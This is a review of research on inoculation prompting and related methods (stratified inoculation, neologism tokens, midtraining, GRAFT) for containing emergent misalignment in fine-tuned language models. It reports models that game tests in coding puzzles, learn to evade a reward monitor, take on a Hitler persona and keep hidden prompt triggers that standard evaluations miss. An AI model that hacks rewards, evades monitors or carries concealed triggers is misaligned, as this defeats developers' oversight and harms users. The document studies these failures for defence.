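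The other inoculation prompt they tried, about answering personal questions as a famous twentieth-century person might, left a much narrower trigger. With the exact prompt, the models claimed to be Hitler 90% of the time. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" stopped them, yet some paraphrases with very different wording brought the persona back. Some prompts also raised the rate of misaligned answers from 2% to as much as 13% without restoring the persona, so a developer who checked only whether the model still called itself Hitler would have missed the increase.

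Dubiński and colleagues present the two prompts as examples of what can happen and don't claim a general pattern. They also cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani on a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The prompts that best protected the model during training were also the strongest triggers when he used them again afterward. If this is common, a developer can't avoid the problem just by picking a more effective prompt.

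### The educational models again

Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the educational dataset gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" was added, while the original model gave none. Until then, the dataset had seemed to show that an innocent reason for writing insecure code prevents emergent misalignment altogether.

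Dubiński and colleagues then retested the dataset on a larger scale. They placed each general question inside a message from a user preparing class materials, with a note that the answer "does not intentionally contain errors". Seven GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, but almost never did so when asked the questions without this framing. One model replied to a framed question about gender roles that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers with either wording.

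The educational versions of GPT-4o, the model in the original study, were misaligned only 0.3% of the time with the classroom message and 0.4% of the time when the question came inside a template for a web application. The original conclusion therefore nearly holds for GPT-4o, but not for GPT-4.1.

The educational prompts differed in wording and in the reason they gave, but the classroom setting they shared was enough to produce a conditional habit. The GPT-4.1 result therefore also shows that such a habit does not need one fixed sentence.

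### Why a trigger remains

According to Dubiński and colleagues, a model trained on bad answers can change how it behaves in general, or it can learn to behave badly when certain features are present, such as code templates or role-play instructions. They propose that inoculation mainly reduces the general change. Ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code produces both effects. In the original study, it led GPT-4o to give misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the questions resembled coding tasks.

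A model can learn to associate bad behavior with a cue without seeing good examples that lack the cue. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* trained models from three families only on harmful examples with triggers, and the triggers still confined the misalignment. An ordinary inoculated dataset has the same structure, because every example carries the inoculation prompt.

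Using an invented token in place of ordinary words may not narrow the range of prompts that bring the behavior back. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained such a token, but related test prompts without it still raised misalignment. Negated versions of the training prompt often did too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

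### Training on the model's own answers

The experiments so far used off-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it did not write. GPT-4.1, for instance, trained on insecure code written by Claude. If a model would already have given the training answers under the inoculation prompt, the expectation explanation predicts that training will change little, even when the prompt is used again afterward. Dubiński and colleagues tested this prediction with a dataset they call Obvious Lies.

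The researchers told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. When asked for the position of Mars in the solar system, GPT-4.1 put it eleventh and Qwen put it 47th. A judge model removed refusals, correct answers and any hint that the mistake was deliberate. Because a model learns almost nothing from an unfiltered sample of its own answers, the researchers also discarded every answer containing a word beginning with "a". They then trained each model on its own answers and, separately, on the other model's answers to the same 6,000 questions, keeping the instruction as the inoculation prompt.

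The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to general questions when the researchers put the exact inoculation prompt back. It includes two repeats of the experiment, one with a stricter filter and one with DeepSeek-V3.1 and a longer prompt that presented the wrong answers as a game.

| Model | Version of the experiment | Trained on its own answers | Trained on another model's answers |
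|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Original | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Stricter filter | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Longer prompt | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Longer prompt | 15.1% | 16.1% |

The misconduct went against the prompt itself, which asked for lies only about trivia. On-policy training helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek but usually not Qwen.

The filters may explain part of Qwen's inconsistency. The first one passed only 22% of Qwen's answers, leaving a rather untypical sample, while the stricter one passed 45%. With the stricter filter, the rate after training on Qwen's own answers fell sharply, while the rate after training on GPT-4.1's answers hardly changed. This suggests that the second sample of Qwen's answers was closer to what Qwen normally writes, although Dubiński and colleagues emphasize that the stricter filter made GPT-4.1's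 answers more foreign to Qwen.

To examine this more gradually, the researchers collected wrong answers from five models and ranked them by how probable each was for the model they were about to train. They then made five datasets, from the most to the least probable answers. For DeepSeek with inoculation, misalignment under the exact prompt rose from 0.2% in the first dataset to 8.7% in the fourth, then slipped to 7.4% in the fifth. For Qwen, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. (One sentence of the paper describes the measure as the share of "obviously wrong" answers, but the rest of the account treats it as misalignment.)

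On-policy training worked even better with the educational data. When the classroom message was used again, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 8.0% of the time if it had been trained on Claude's insecure code and 0% of the time if it had been trained on its own. With a second way of generating the code, the rates were 7.3% and 0.05%. With bad security advice instead of code, they were 11.6% and 0%.

Different test prompts may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 11.6% that remained in the trivia experiment. The classroom message resembled the training prompts without copying them, and even denied any intentional errors. In the trivia experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers also showed no misalignment under two similar prompts, which asked for "obvious answers" and "right answers". For GPT-4.1, on-policy training appears to stop similar prompts from triggering misalignment, but not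 the exact training prompt.

Training a model on its own (on-policy) answers does not prevent misalignment without the permissive framing. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own insecure code and the user had not asked for vulnerabilities, 28.7% of its answers to plain questions were misaligned. When it trained on its own bad security advice, the rate was 76.8%, higher than the 56.3% after training on Qwen's bad advice.

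### Reasoning before the answer

Models in Anthropic's reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues suspected that this reasoning works as an additional inoculation because it gives an innocent explanation for each bad answer, for example that the user wants a wrong answer. To test this, they had Qwen reason before giving its false trivia answers, then trained DeepSeek on these answers with and without the reasoning. They tested the trained models with reasoning turned off.

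Under the exact inoculation prompt, DeepSeek was misaligned 3.1% of the time after training with the reasoning and 6.3% after training without it. The difference between these two figures isolates the effect of the reasoning. The researchers also compare both figures with the 18.4% from the earlier DeepSeek experiment, but that experiment differed in other ways. Its answers had at most eight words while the new ones had at least twenty, and the new data kept empty reasoning markers even where the reasoning was removed.

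Training on DeepSeek's answers with reasoning did not reduce misalignment in Qwen. Under the exact prompt, Qwen was misaligned 17.0% of the time, compared with 15% to 16% in the earlier experiments. The paper's main text describes a weaker version of the same effect in Qwen, but the detailed results do not show it.

### How far this applies to reinforcement learning

Anthropic reported that inoculation cut misalignment by 75–90% in its coding study. Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why their results look much worse. Anthropic's training was presumably on-policy, and it included reasoning. Its models also learned reward hacking, which is less strongly associated with bad character than insecure code or a Nazi persona. Anthropic also tested its models without the inoculation prompt, so the 75–90% figure doesn't measure conditional misalignment.

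The argument about bad character is the least convincing. The researchers support it with three rates: nearly 100% for the Hitler persona, up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for the trivia lies. But the first is how often the model gave its name as Hitler, while the other two are rates of misaligned answers. When measured by misaligned answers, the Hitler models reached 13% under their inoculation prompt, well below the insecure-code models.

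Anthropic also tried an off-policy version, in which it took finished episodes from training, rewrote their prompts to say that hacking was acceptable, and fine-tuned a model on them. This did not prevent misalignment, which was most noticeable when the model worked on tasks as an agent. The result is some reason for concern about recontextualization, which also changes the prompt after the model has written its answers. But recontextualization repeats the change throughout reinforcement learning with fresh answers from the current model, so it could work better.

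There is little direct evidence from reinforcement learning. The cheating in *Countdown-Code* was clearly tied to the loophole instruction, but the comparison covered only prompts with and without it, so it doesn't show what a harmless or opposite instruction would do. Dubiński and colleagues did no reinforcement learning and call for such tests. Their experiments make it plausible that on-policy training with reasoning leaves fewer triggers, but results differed too much between GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Qwen to assume this for a given model.

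### Predicting triggers from activations

Nobody can test every system prompt, so it would help to know in advance which ones are likely to be triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Rose Nayoung Kwon and colleagues tried to predict this from the model's activations. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five datasets of bad advice about medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security. Every example included the malicious-assistant prompt. In other experiments, they taught the models to answer in another language and inoculated them against writing in capital letters.

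The researchers then chose a range of system prompts by hand and measured two things for each. The first was how often the prompt brought back the suppressed behavior. The second was how closely the model's internal state under that prompt resembled its state during training:

S(t) = (1/n) Σ cos(h(q, t), μ).

Here h(q, t) is the list of activations in one layer after the model has read system prompt t and question q but before it begins to answer, and μ is the average of these lists over all the inoculated training examples. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum runs over n questions. The researchers used different questions for the two measurements so that the content of particular questions could not produce a match.

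With no system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter models were misaligned 1.2% of the time on average. The malicious-assistant prompt raised this to 48.1%, and prompts about risky advice or unusual tips also raised it. The table shows how well two kinds of similarity predicted the ranking of the prompts from weakest to strongest trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. The text measure uses a separate language model to compare the meaning of each test prompt with that of the inoculation prompt.

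| Behavior and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Activations predicted better than text similarity in every case. Text similarity probably failed for capitals because the test included prompts that forbade them, which are about the same subject as the inoculation prompt but have the opposite effect on most models.

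The correlations may overstate how well the method would find hidden triggers. The test prompts included direct requests such as "You give bad advice", which can make any obedient model misbehave. Telling such a request from a polite prompt is much easier than finding the one harmful prompt among a hundred polite ones. The researchers also correlated similarity with the total rate of misconduct rather than the increase over the original model, and they picked the layer with the strongest correlation, although they report doing so on held-out prompts.

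Kwon and colleagues stress that their results are correlational. They did not alter the activations to see whether the misconduct changed, and they studied only two behaviors in one family of models. Even so, a developer with access to a model's activations could use the measure to rank thousands of candidate prompts with little compute and then test the most suspicious ones in full, though the developer would still have to come up with the candidates.

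### Is a conditional problem still an improvement?

Dubiński and colleagues also studied two other common remedies. The first was to mix good conversations into the training data. After GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations, under 0.4% of its answers to plain questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings. The second remedy, training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code, worked much better, but the same system prompt still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it.

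One could reply to these findings that a model that misbehaves only under unusual prompts is better than one that misbehaves everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues agree, provided that developers know about the remaining risk, and their figures for GPT-4.1 support this view. In the table, the educational request is the inoculation prompt, and another model wrote the training answers.

| Training answers | Test | Misaligned without the educational request | Misaligned with it |
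|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Plain questions | 57.7% | 0.2% |
| Insecure code | Classroom message | 64.1% | 8.0% |
| Bad security advice | Plain questions | 56.3% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | Classroom message | 67.8% | 11.6% |

Inoculation helped greatly here even when the trigger was present. The clearest exception was the Hitler models, whose inoculation prompt brought out the persona far more often than ordinary training had.

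The stronger objection is that inoculation may hide a fault from the developer. A model that praises dictators in answer to plain questions will fail its tests, and the developer will look for the faulty data. An inoculated model may pass, and the developer may release it with the fault still there. The benefit of inoculation therefore depends on whether the developer also searches for prompts that trigger the behavior, or treats passing the tests as proof that the problem is gone.

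Standard evaluations are poorly suited to finding these prompts. The usual test of emergent misalignment asks eight questions 100 times each, often with no system prompt. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the model misbehaves in 11.6% of those. A million conversations would then produce about 12 misaligned answers. If the test prompts don't contain the trigger, none of the 800 test answers would be misaligned, and asking the same questions thousands more times wouldn't reveal the problem.

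Averages can also hide large differences between questions and between training runs. In the on-policy experiment with educational code, the overall rate after training on Claude's answers was 8.0%, but the rate on the question about gender roles was 30.4%. Models trained in the same way on the Hitler data differed by as much as 90 percentage points under a single prompt, so the results of one training run are a poor predictor of the next.

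More realistic tests help only if they include the cues that trigger the behavior. In Anthropic's coding study, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agent tasks after safety training had removed it from chat. Dubiński and colleagues recommend making evaluations as broad as possible, or using tools that search for odd behavior by drawing on patterns in the training data.

Unlike someone who unknowingly trained on bad data, a developer who used inoculation wrote the prompt and knows where to start looking. The developer could easily test the exact sentence, paraphrases, its opposite, and harmless descriptions of an assistant written in the same form. The developer can also keep customers from using the exact sentence, but it would be unreasonable to block every prompt that asks for a truthful assistant. For those prompts, the developer has to weaken the trigger in training.

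## Variants that limit the trigger or spare wanted behavior

Plain inoculation prompting has two common side effects. Ordinary English prompts can bring the unwanted behavior back, and the model may learn less of the wanted behavior in the same training answers. Rewording the prompt from example to example preserves more of the wanted behavior, but the unwanted behavior often still appears. In 2026 researchers tried larger changes, such as adding the prompt to only part of the data or replacing the English sentence with a password, an adapter or an invented token. GRAFT uses no prompt and instead deletes the part of the model that learned to cheat.

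### Prompting only the bad examples

In selective inoculation, developers add the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait and give the rest an ordinary prompt. If a third of the answers in a coding dataset are hard-coded, only the prompts for that third include a request to hard-code. The model then trains on good answers under the kind of prompt users will send, and no example trains it to ignore an instruction. However, developers need to know which examples show the trait.

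Sorting the examples doesn't help much when almost every one mixes wanted and unwanted behavior. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, built six such datasets. In one example, a user asks where to keep $5,000 set aside for emergencies, and the answer uses dense financial vocabulary to recommend leveraged funds, which multiply both gains and losses. The researchers wanted the model to learn the vocabulary but not the recklessness. For a small part of the data, they used clean answers that kept the vocabulary but recommended something safe, such as an insured savings account.

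One experiment compared three ways of assigning prompts to the same data, in which 5% of the examples were clean. Giving the clean examples a neutral prompt, as in selective inoculation, reduced average leakage and preserved more of the wanted trait than inoculating everything. Giving the clean examples many different prompts reduced leakage further. The results varied by dataset, and the single neutral prompt increased leakage when the unwanted trait was a poetic style.

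Their full method, stratified inoculation prompting, also repeats the clean examples until they fill a quarter of the training run. In a run of 5,000 examples, 250 clean answers appear five times each alongside 3,750 inoculated ones. The clean answers come with four kinds of system prompt, in roughly equal numbers:

- neutral descriptions of an assistant
- unrelated facts, such as that honey stays edible for a very long time
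- descriptions of the opposite behavior, such as careful financial guidance
- an explicit order not to follow the inoculation prompt

The descriptions of opposite behavior address a known weakness of plain inoculation, after which even "You write secure code" can bring back misconduct.

The table compares the two methods on scores from 0 to 100, averaged over three training runs. Leakage is the average score for the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompts that do not request it.

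| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Leakage, plain → stratified | Wanted trait, plain → stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Introducing itself | Sycophancy | 50.7 → 25.3 | 93.6 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters | 31.1 → 5.2 | 52.9 → 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating its confidence | Poetic style | 21.0 → 14.1 | 67.9 → 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Historical context | Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 → 31.6 | 76.7 → 83.0 |
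| OLMo 2 32B | Technical vocabulary | Reckless financial advice | 79.1 → 28.6 | 87.9 → 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Advice that depends on circumstances | Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 → 29.7 | 82.9 → 90.2 |

Leakage fell in every dataset. The wanted trait became stronger in five of the six, although two of those gains were within the noise. Broad misalignment also fell for all three kinds of harmful advice, from 11.0–29.3% of answers to 2.1–12.6%. Repeating the clean examples explains part of the improvement, because plain inoculation also did better with the same repetition. But stratified inoculation still beat that version on both measures, and the two differed only in the prompts on the clean examples.

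A simpler alternative, tested as a control, is to discard the mixed answers and train only on the 250 clean ones, repeating each about 20 times. The resulting models leaked less on average than the stratified ones in all six datasets and showed the wanted trait slightly more strongly in three. On the financial data, though, the researchers excluded nearly half the answers as too garbled to score, probably because of overtraining. A developer with a few hundred clean examples still has good reason to try this first. Stratified inoculation makes more sense when the clean examples alone can't teach the wanted trait, as with the historical context, where the score was 66.2 after clean-only training and 83.0 after stratified inoculation.

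Leakage rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues put bad answers among the supposedly clean ones, but putting clean answers among the inoculated ones made little difference. A developer who is unsure whether an example is clean should therefore inoculate it.

The inoculation prompt remains a trigger, though a narrower one. After stratified training on French and capitals, the exact prompt still produced 90.6% uppercase text, while other requests for capitals produced only 14.0%. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under the prompt with clean ones reduced the unwanted trait roughly in proportion to the number replaced, but this requires many more clean answers and does not remove the trigger.

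### Passwords and frozen adapters

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried to restrict the trigger by adding a clause to the inoculation prompt stating that it applies only when a certain password is present. In training, they paired bad answers with the correct password and some clean answers with wrong ones. A company could then delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model. In all six datasets, the correct password brought out the unwanted trait much more strongly than any wrong or altered password.

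However, a wrong password can still make a model's advice more dangerous. In November 2026 Africa and Holmes tested the lock on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, which they had trained on dangerous sports advice or bad financial advice. Altered spellings and some wrong passwords made the advice more dangerous than the original models' advice, by 0.14 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering out variant spellings did not solve the problem. In one model, the clause worked as a trigger even without a password.

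An inoculation adapter is a removable set of weights that supplies the unwanted trait during training, in place of a written prompt. It worked well in its developers' own experiments.

Africa and Holmes got much worse results from adapters on the sports data. They had added historical background to every training answer as the trait they wanted the models to learn, but the models trained with adapters learned almost none of it. The adapter may have supplied the background along with the dangerous advice, leaving the model little to learn. A request for playfulness similarly held back empathy in Wichers's experiment.

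### A token that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes propose a different replacement, which they call neologism inoculation prompting. A model's tokenizer splits typed text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model stores an input row of numbers for reading it and an output row for writing it. The method adds a token to this vocabulary and later takes it away:

1. Developers create the new token by copying both rows of the word "thing". They collect about 1,000 requests, each with one answer that shows the unwanted trait and one that does not. The model then practices on questions about these answers, such as which of two contains more of the quality that the new token names. Only the token's two rows change.
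2. Developers freeze the two rows and fine-tune the model on 5,000 examples. Half show the unwanted trait, and their entire system prompt is the new token. The other half consists of 500 clean answers, repeated about five times each, with the same four kinds of prompts as in stratified inoculation.
3. Before release, developers delete the two rows. Users cannot type the token because the tokenizer splits everything they write into the remaining vocabulary.

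Matching the answers in the first step helps the token stand for the trait, since both answers in a pair are about the same topic. For questions q with correct answers a, training minimizes

−E[log p(a | q)] + 0.1 Σ max(0, ‖v‖ − m)².

The sum is over the two new rows v, where ‖v‖ is the length of a row and m is the median length of the model's existing input rows. The second term penalizes rows longer than m, which keeps the new token similar in scale to ordinary tokens.

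The researchers tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, with three training runs each. The four main tasks involved bad advice on sports, finance and medicine, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The wanted trait in each task was giving historical background.

The table gives the sports results in the order Qwen / Gemma / OLMo. The trigger rate is the share of answers to general questions that are misaligned when a user types the English inoculation prompt or a close variant. Retention is the share of answers that include historical background. Leakage is how dangerous the sports advice is when no prompt asks for danger.

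| Method | Trigger rate (%) | Retention (%) | Leakage (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2 / 38.7 / 1.7 | 89.7 / 94.5 / 49.5 | 0.887 / 0.769 / 0.425 |
| Plain inoculation | 43.9 / 28.7 / 13.9 | 19.3 / 14.3 / 25.8 | 0.285 / 0.194 / 0.424 |
| Reworded prompts | 54.8 / 38.8 / 9.1 | 71.7 / 23.2 / 45.2 | 0.645 / 0.220 / 0.564 |
| Frozen adapter | 8.4 / 44.3 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 6.0 / 1.3 | 0.321 / 0.220 / 0.320 |
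| Stratified | 32.1 / 19.5 / 12.2 | 96.2 / 77.0 / 48.5 | 0.137 / 0.124 / 0.244 |
| Stratified, more clean data | 27.9 / 14.6 / 7.2 | 96.7 / 85.8 / 58.7 | 0.128 / 0.106 / 0.210 |
| Stratified with password | 4.0 / 4.6 / 2.8 | 97.0 / 65.5 / 44.0 | 0.129 / 0.119 / 0.239 |
| New token | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0 | 98.5 / 89.2 / 48.8 | 0.119 / 0.120 / 0.216 |

The clean examples seem to account for most of the improvement in leakage and retention over plain inoculation, since stratified inoculation with the same clean data does about as well as the new token. The token mainly lowers the trigger rate, though that comparison somewhat favors it because models trained with the token never trained under the English prompt.

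A fairer test is whether anything else a user might type can trigger the dangerous advice in place of the token. Africa and Holmes tried 21 prompts, including translations of the English request, malicious personas and look-alikes of the token. On sports and finance, the most effective prompt made the advice at most 0.02 more dangerous than the original model's. On medical advice, the increase was between 0.12 and 0.27, and larger still after stratified inoculation. These figures leave out role-play prompts, which can make fine-tuned models misbehave whether or not developers inoculated them.

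In one of two control experiments, the researchers did not train the token and left its rows identical to those of "thing". The trigger rate for English prompts was about as low as with a trained token (2.0% compared with 1.8%, averaged over sports and finance), so avoiding English accounts for the low rate. But typing the word "thing" then brought the dangerous advice back in Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token itself did. Training the rows prevented this and slightly reduced leakage.

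The second experiment trained the English prompt on the same matched answers. The prompt's average trigger rate rose from 17.9% to 25.7%, and leakage hardly changed. Teaching a model more about what a prompt means is therefore risky if users can type that prompt.

The token hides the unwanted trait without removing it. When the researchers restored the deleted row, the dangerous advice returned.

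OLMo also lost some of its wanted behavior under this method. It gave historical background in 26.5% of its financial answers and 14.8% of its medical answers, compared with 53.3% and 57.5% after stratified inoculation on the same clean data. Some of this behavior had apparently become tied to the token as well. With the token present, OLMo's activations favored words such as "originated" and "began", which often open a historical account.

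### Where the new token failed

Africa and Holmes also tried four tasks from earlier studies. On *School of Reward Hacks*, the new token held the trigger rate to at most 3.4%, compared with up to 14.7% after stratified inoculation. On the Python problems, it reduced hard-coding on request from 75.6% to 29.7% in Qwen and from 80.9% to 10.4% in OLMo. Gemma still hard-coded on request 73.7% of the time, though the original Gemma had almost always done so. Results also varied by token. With four tokens trained in the same way for Qwen, hard-coding on ordinary prompts ranged from 4% to 14%, and the researchers found no reliable way to choose the best token beforehand.

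The method failed on sycophancy. After training with the token on the greatest-common-divisor data, Qwen confirmed users' wrong answers 27.4% of the time without being asked to, compared with 29.8% after training without inoculation and 17.7% after stratified inoculation. OLMo became slightly more sycophantic with the token than without any inoculation. The researchers left out Gemma because this data did not make it sycophantic. The method failed because the models had learned to agree with users on ordinary prompts, which deleting the token can't undo. Users had not found a way around the deletion, since typed prompts could not imitate the token here either.

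It failed on harassment too. Without a request for rudeness, replies to Reddit posts were about as hostile as after stratified inoculation. When a user asked for a mean and disrespectful reply, harassment scores were between 40.6 and 54.2 out of 100, compared with about 25 after stratified inoculation. The original Qwen and OLMo already harassed people when asked, so a user did not need the token to get such replies.

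Stronger, automated attacks recovered part of the dangerous behavior in Gemma and OLMo, but not in Qwen. The prompts that worked were either highly irregular or openly asked for bad advice, so Africa and Holmes expect an ordinary input filter to catch them easily, though they did not test one.

### Giving the token a meaning in midtraining

Developers can also teach a model what a new token means before fine-tuning begins. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, from September 2026, does this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later training. The researchers wrote 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a quarantine mode. The new token stands for this mode. In one document, an AI in quarantine mode plays down the symptoms of a possible heart attack, and a researcher explains in a note that it would normally tell the user to call emergency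 services.

They trained a 120-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. After teaching the model to hold conversations, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. Some versions of the data also used a harmless style for the model to learn, such as German or Shakespearean prose.

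Without the token in the test prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and misaligned answers on broader tests 17% of the time. The rates were 49% and 41% for a model trained with the same fine-tuning prompts but no midtraining documents. The harmless styles carried over to ordinary prompts, although capitals and poetic writing did so less than with plain inoculation prompting. Plain inoculation prompting also led to risky advice less often than the midtrained model gave it, with about the same level of broad misalignment.

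The protection weakened when the test prompt mentioned a related setting:

| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Assistant in "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Assistant in "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Assistant in "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

None of these prompts contained the token. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four gave the same low rates, so fine-tuning must have turned the related words into triggers. There are two likely reasons. The fine-tuning prompts put the token inside ordinary English sentences about the assistant's environment, and a user can type everything in those sentences except the token. The documents also described quarantine as a place for safety research, which is close in meaning to a sandbox or a simulation.

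Experiments by Africa and Holmes support the first reason. When they put English wording around their own token, part of what the model learned became tied to that wording. A token needs some meaning to work as an inoculation prompt, but if the model learns that meaning from English documents, it may also connect the token to words that users can type.

The effect of midtraining also depended on the model and the amount of data. It had no consistent benefit in a 30-billion-parameter model and mixed results in one with 550 billion. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the 120-billion-parameter model worse, possibly because the many examples of misconduct began to outweigh the statements confining it to quarantine mode. Documents that gave quarantine mode a meaning unrelated to misconduct, such as relating every question to baking, still lowered broad misalignment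 by an average of 13 points, compared with about 20 points for the documents about unsafe behavior. Much of the effect may therefore come from a fixed context rather than from what the model learned about safety.

Midtraining did better in one reinforcement learning experiment, where a judge model rewarded dangerous advice. When the midtraining documents covered a mix of unsafe behaviors, misalignment on ordinary prompts stayed close to zero in every run, whereas plain inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, plain inoculation worked better, and formatting instructions in a test prompt made the midtrained models more misaligned.

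### Sending detected cheating into weights that developers delete

Hiding a trait behind a prompt or token leaves the trait in the model. An alternative is to control where in the model the trait develops, then delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train a network so that different data changes different regions of it. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues adapted this to reward hacking in a method called Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT).

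GRAFT adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. The model uses both while it writes answers in training, and a monitor flags the cheating it can recognize. Let U, F and C be the changes to the weights that training would make from unflagged answers, flagged answers and a separate set of tasks where cheating is impossible. The updates are then roughly

adapter to keep: U + C

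adapter to delete: U + 2F.

On the tasks without cheating, the model uses only the adapter it will keep, so that this adapter learns to work alone. Flagged answers count double because they change only one adapter instead of two. Without the doubling, training would reinforce detected cheating less than undetected cheating, which would encourage evading the monitor.

A monitor that lowers the reward gives the model an incentive to evade it. In one of the small test environments, a model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor recognized "actually" but not "indeed". When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged when the model writes with both adapters, so evading the monitor brings no benefit in those answers. The small environments had no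 separate set of tasks without cheating, and in them the researchers did penalize flagged answers that the model wrote with only the adapter it would keep, but such answers were a minority.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and the *Countdown-Code* puzzles, where a model can alter the test that checks its arithmetic. The monitor recognized only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When training penalized this, the model stopped but learned to remove one of the test's rules instead, which it did in about 26% of its answers without the monitor detecting it.

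With GRAFT, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of answers while both adapters were attached. After the researchers deleted one adapter, cheating of any kind fell to 1.6%, below the starting model's 4.7%. The model also solved 16 to 19 percentage points more puzzles honestly than the starting model, depending on which reported figures one uses. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating less and taught the model less arithmetic. But when cheating was possible on only half the puzzles, it matched GRAFT on both measures without a monitor during training.

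Ward and colleagues offer several explanations for why undetected cheating stayed rare. If a model already gets full reward from one trick, training does little to push it toward others, which probably accounts for the puzzle result. The adapter that developers later delete may also act as an inoculation. By making cheating likely in general, it would make an undetected cheat less surprising, so that cheat would change the other adapter less. Alternatively, the deleted adapter may absorb most of what the model learns from such a cheat. The evidence for the last two explanations is limited.

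The researchers also tested GRAFT in supervised fine-tuning, using Qwen3-32B and recordings of AI agents doing coding tasks. Half the recordings contained cheating, but GRAFT had labels for only a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT-trained model never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. However, a developer might not want a model to ignore such an instruction. Without the instruction, most methods left cheating below about 5%, so GRAFT's advantage was unclear. Each method had only one training run.

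### What hiding and deleting cost

Africa and Holmes compared GRAFT with their own method on the same data. The figures are again in the order Qwen / Gemma / OLMo. For tastes, leakage measures how unpopular the model's preferences are.

| Task | Leakage, new token | Leakage, GRAFT | Retention, new token (%) | Retention, GRAFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.119 / 0.120 / 0.216 | 0.084 / 0.079 / 0.112 | 98.5 / 89.2 / 48.8 | 89.2 / 12.7 / 75.7 |
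| Finance | 0.092 / 0.089 / 0.137 | 0.072 / 0.083 / 0.081 | 98.5 / 75.3 / 26.5 | 84.8 / 7.8 / 94.2 |
| Medical | 0.162 / 0.174 / 0.189 | 0.134 / 0.179 / 0.170 | 96.7 / 94.5 / 14.8 | 78.5 / 43.2 / 80.5 |
| Tastes | 0.098 / 0.098 / 0.105 | 0.070 / 0.053 / 0.070 | 98.2 / 88.2 / 45.3 | 62.8 / 35.5 / 91.3 |

GRAFT leaked less in 11 of the 12 comparisons. With GRAFT, Qwen lost some of the historical background and Gemma lost most of it, but OLMo kept much more than it did with the new token. GRAFT also failed in three cases on the tasks from earlier studies, and in one of them Gemma produced nonsense after the deletion. Where GRAFT trained properly, it did much better on harassment. Qwen and OLMo scored about 4 out of 100 on ordinary prompts, compared with about 20 with the new token.

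The way the data was built helps explain the losses in Qwen and Gemma. Every harmful answer also contained historical background, so the adapter that learned the bad advice learned the background too, and the researchers deleted both. In the arithmetic puzzles, a cheating answer contains little honest problem-solving, so deleting the adapter removes less useful skill. Even then, unflagged answers update both adapters, and some useful skill can end up in the one that developers remove. GRAFT is meant for monitors that miss some harmful examples, but Africa and Holmes labeled every one, so the comparison doesn't test GRAFT's main strength.

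Hiding a risky ability has an advantage when developers want to keep it for trusted users. For example, knowing how to attack computer systems also helps people defend them, so a company could restore the token for security researchers. But hiding is a weakness if the model's weights become public, because they still contain the behavior. Automated attacks recovered dangerous advice from Gemma and OLMo after inoculation with the new token, but the same attacks recovered almost none after GRAFT.

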